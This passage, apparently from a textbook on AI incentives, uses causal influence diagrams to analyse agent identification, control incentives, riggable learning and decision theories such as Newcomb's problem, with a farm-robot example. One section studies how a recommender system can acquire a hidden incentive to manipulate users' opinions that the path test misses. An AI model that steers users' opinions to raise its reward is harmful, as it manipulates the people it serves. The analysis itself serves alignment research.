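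The last assumption is the most restrictive. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the machine share a utility function, so the procedure labels them as one agent. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct readings. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out only correctness.

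A trained system raises a similar question about what to count as the agent. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and the thermostat alone as a device. They treat a reinforcement learning policy the same way because it is usually frozen after training.

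This limits how far the experiment can settle the earlier dispute over whether a trained farm robot seeks a high score or just plants what the slip names. Suppose the owner announces that only mismatched crops will earn anything. A robot that seeks a high score and understands the announcement will plant the opposite of what the slip names, while one that has only learned to follow slips will still plant the named crop. But if the owner retrains both robots under the new payoffs, both will learn to plant the opposite crop, so the experiment will have detected only the training process.

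### When the path test misses an incentive

Mechanism variables also reveal a weakness in the path test for control incentives. Everitt and colleagues suggested a reward for the earlier example of a system that shifts its users' opinions through the posts it recommends. The reward is based on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. In the resulting graph, no path runs from the recommendations through the user's later opinions to the reward, so the system appears to have no incentive to change those opinions.

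Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the click predictor came from. If engineers fitted it to the behaviour of past users, who had changed their minds after seeing recommendations, then how people change their minds affects the function that computes the reward. The system's decision rule adapts to that function. The ordinary graph therefore leaves out a path from the mechanism behind the later opinions, through the mechanism behind the reward, to the decision rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of nodes other than decisions.

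Their procedure also helps with the actor-critic system, where the path test found no control incentive even though the actor behaved as if it had one. It identifies two agents, a critic whose rule responds directly to how the world works and an actor whose rule responds to the critic's. If the modeller leaves out the critic, the coarser graph contains one agent, which does have a control incentive on the state of the world.

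A later result addresses the reverse problem of inferring an agent's environment from its choices. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), for almost all influence diagrams that meet its assumptions, an observer who knows the optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of utility. The proof works by finding the mixture at which the best decision switches. On the farm, an observer could vary the owner's chance of writing "wheat" and tell the robot the new value each time. The robot would switch from barley to wheat when the chance passed 2/7, so the observer could infer that a matching wheat field is worth two and a half times as much as a matching barley field.

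### Changes that only some agents know about

With several agents, a change to the utility function can be pre-policy for one and post-policy for another. For instance, the owner might tell the robot that barley is now worth 8 but not tell the seed merchant, who expects the robot to plant wheat and so stocks only wheat seed. The robot would now choose barley but can't get the seed to plant it.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the theory to such cases in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*. They build every intervention from four operations: replacing the distribution of an ordinary variable, replacing a mechanism, adding a variable, and removing one. They prove that, whichever changes each agent can see, one can arrange the operations in a sequence so that each agent chooses its policy at the stage that matches what it knows. Some steps may undo earlier ones. To find the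 outcome, one finds an equilibrium at each stage, fixes the policies of the agents whose turn it is, and applies the next changes.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners cooperate, each gets one year in jail, and if both defect, each gets two. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Now suppose mutual cooperation will let both go free, but only Alice knows this, so Bob still defects. For Alice, mutual cooperation has become a second equilibrium, because she would gain nothing by defecting against a Bob who cooperates. If she chooses by tossing a coin, the prisoners' expected total rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the change only made one outcome more attractive.

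Mishra and colleagues also represent commitment as an intervention on a decision rule. In one of their games, the leader has a dominant action, one that is better whatever the follower does, and earns 2 in equilibrium. If the leader visibly commits to the other action, the follower responds differently and the leader earns 3. Switching actions after the follower had chosen would not have produced this gain. Fixing a rule can therefore have effects that fixing an action does not, provided that someone else responds to the rule.

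### A slip written by someone who foresees the robot's choice

The person may respond before the agent acts, by predicting what it will do. Suppose the owner writes the slip the night before and seals it in an envelope, so the robot can't read or change it. The owner knows the robot well enough to foresee what it will plant. An owner who expects barley makes plans to sell barley, so is less likely to ask for wheat. The owner writes "wheat" with probability 0.3 if they foresee wheat and 0.1 if they foresee barley.

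| What the owner foresaw | Plant wheat | Plant barley |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 3 | 2.8 |
| Barley | 1 | 3.6 |

If the slip is already written, the comparison is between the two crops within a row. Wheat is better if the owner predicted wheat (3 against 2.8), and barley is better if the owner predicted barley (3.6 against 1). Both choices are stable, because the robot gains nothing by switching from the crop the owner predicted.

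If the robot is instead choosing a policy, and the owner will predict it correctly, the crop will match the forecast. Barley is then worth 3.6 and wheat 3, so barley is better.

```
   Π -------------> M_R
   |                 |
   v                 v
   A --> S --> U <-- R
```

There is no arrow from A to R, because the crop can't change a slip that already exists. The path from the robot to the slip starts at the robot's decision rule, which the owner anticipated.

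*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) recommends that modellers always make accurate predictions depend on the agent's rule instead of its action. Suppose the robot could open the envelope, and the owner tried to write down the crop it would plant. A robot that always planted the other crop would make every such prediction false, and the graph would contain a loop from the slip to the crop and back. The owner can still predict what the robot would plant if it read "wheat", because the robot's rule determines that, whatever word is on the slip.

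An agent that learns by trial and error may never find the better policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study algorithms that learn a value for each action in environments that respond to the agent's policy. They call a policy ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that these algorithms can converge only to ratifiable policies. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases the algorithms normally don't converge at all.

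On the farm, planting wheat and planting barley are both ratifiable, so a robot that has always planted wheat may keep doing so. When it occasionally tries barley, the owner has still predicted that it will nearly always plant wheat, so barley earns about 2.8 and looks worse than wheat. If the owner's odds move in proportion to how often the robot plants wheat, the habit lasts as long as the robot plants wheat more than about 93 per cent of the time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes such results as a reason to evaluate whole policies directly, and implements agents for simple problems of this kind.

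### Three ways to calculate what a choice is worth

Philosophers have argued about such predictions since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if they expected you to take that box alone.

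MacDermott and colleagues show that the main positions in this debate correspond to different operations on the graph:

```
causal          E[U | do(A = a), what the agent has observed]
evidential      E[U | A = a, what the agent has observed]
policy-level    E[U | do(Π = π)]
```

Causal decision theory treats the action as set from outside, which removes the arrow from Π to A. The action then provides no information about the rule or the prediction, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The main argument for this approach is that the contents are already settled, and choosing an action for any reason other than its effects seems bizarre. On the farm, what causal decision theory recommends depends on what the robot believes about itself. The robot plants wheat if it is more than about 93 per cent sure that the owner foresaw wheat, and barley otherwise.

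Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the rest of the situation. If the robot plants barley, that is evidence that its rule is to plant barley and that the owner foresaw this, so the probability that the slip has "wheat" on it is only 0.1. Barley is then worth 3.6 and wheat 3. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The argument for this approach is that agents who follow it nearly always leave with a million dollars, while causal decision theorists almost never do.

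The difficulty is that an action can be evidence of harm without causing it. In an example from the textbook chapter *Intervention*, a potassium deficiency causes both spots in a person's vision and a craving for bananas. Eating a banana is therefore evidence of a deficiency, but refusing one wouldn't cure it. A defender can answer that someone who has noticed the craving already has this evidence, so eating the banana adds none.

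Policy-level theories set the decision rule from outside and don't condition on what the agent has observed. They differ from evidential theory when the agent sees the prediction before acting. Suppose two transparent boxes are on offer. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Causal and evidential theorists who see it full take both boxes, because they can already see the million. The predictor usually foresees this, so they usually find the second box empty and average about $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind averages about $990,000. Causal and evidential theorists would commit to leaving the $1,000 if they could do so in advance. Policy-level theorists argue that an agent can get the same result without a commitment device by acting as it would have committed to act.

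*Intervention* gives a related argument based on the unity of rationality. An action is rational only if it is rational to plan it and to have the character that leads to such plans. Since a one-boxing character is more profitable, one-boxing is rational. David Lewis replied in 1981 that the world sometimes rewards irrationality, but the reward doesn't make it rational. One can also deny the unity and hold that it is rational to develop a one-boxing character and then take both boxes at the last minute.

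Setting the rule can mean two things. Suppose two robots on neighbouring farms run the same code and face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Setting the rule could mean physically rewriting one robot's rule, in which case the other robot still follows the original. It could also mean supposing that the shared code produced a different rule wherever it ran, so that both robots' rules would change. Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the second meaning.

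| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Policy-level, physical causes | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The theories also need different data. Evidential theory needs only observations of what similar agents chose and received. Causal theory needs an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee. The physical version of policy-level theory needs one that assigns rules at random. The farm's owner could combine these two experiments to learn the four numbers in the table of forecasts, by openly giving robots different rules and then secretly changing the crop on a few days. Functional theory has no such experiment, because nobody knows how to measure what would happen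 if a piece of code produced a different result everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a serious gap.

A designer who installs the robot's rule before the owner writes the slip causally affects what the owner writes, so even a causal decision theorist would install the barley rule. Decision theorists still disagree about what the robot should do if it reconsiders in the morning, when the envelope is already sealed.

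### A record in the past that still depends on the policy

A past record can therefore still depend on the agent's policy. The earlier contrast between an envelope filled an hour ago and one still to be filled assumed that whoever filled the first one had not predicted the agent's behavior.

With the sealed slip, the learning process still fits the formula for an uninfluenceable process, because the word depends only on the environment, which here means what the owner wrote. But the process is riggable, because the expected utility function is 0.3u_wheat + 0.7u_barley under one policy and 0.1u_wheat + 0.9u_barley under the other. The proof that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable assumed that a plan carries no evidence about the environment. That assumption fails if someone in the environment has foreseen the plan.

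The counterfactual objective needs a similar correction. If a designer defines the default as an action, do(A = a0), such as standing idle, the slip stays as the owner wrote it for the actual robot, so the word used to score the field still depends on the robot's policy. The designer has to replace the decision rule instead, and score the field by the slip the owner would have written for a robot they expected to stand idle.
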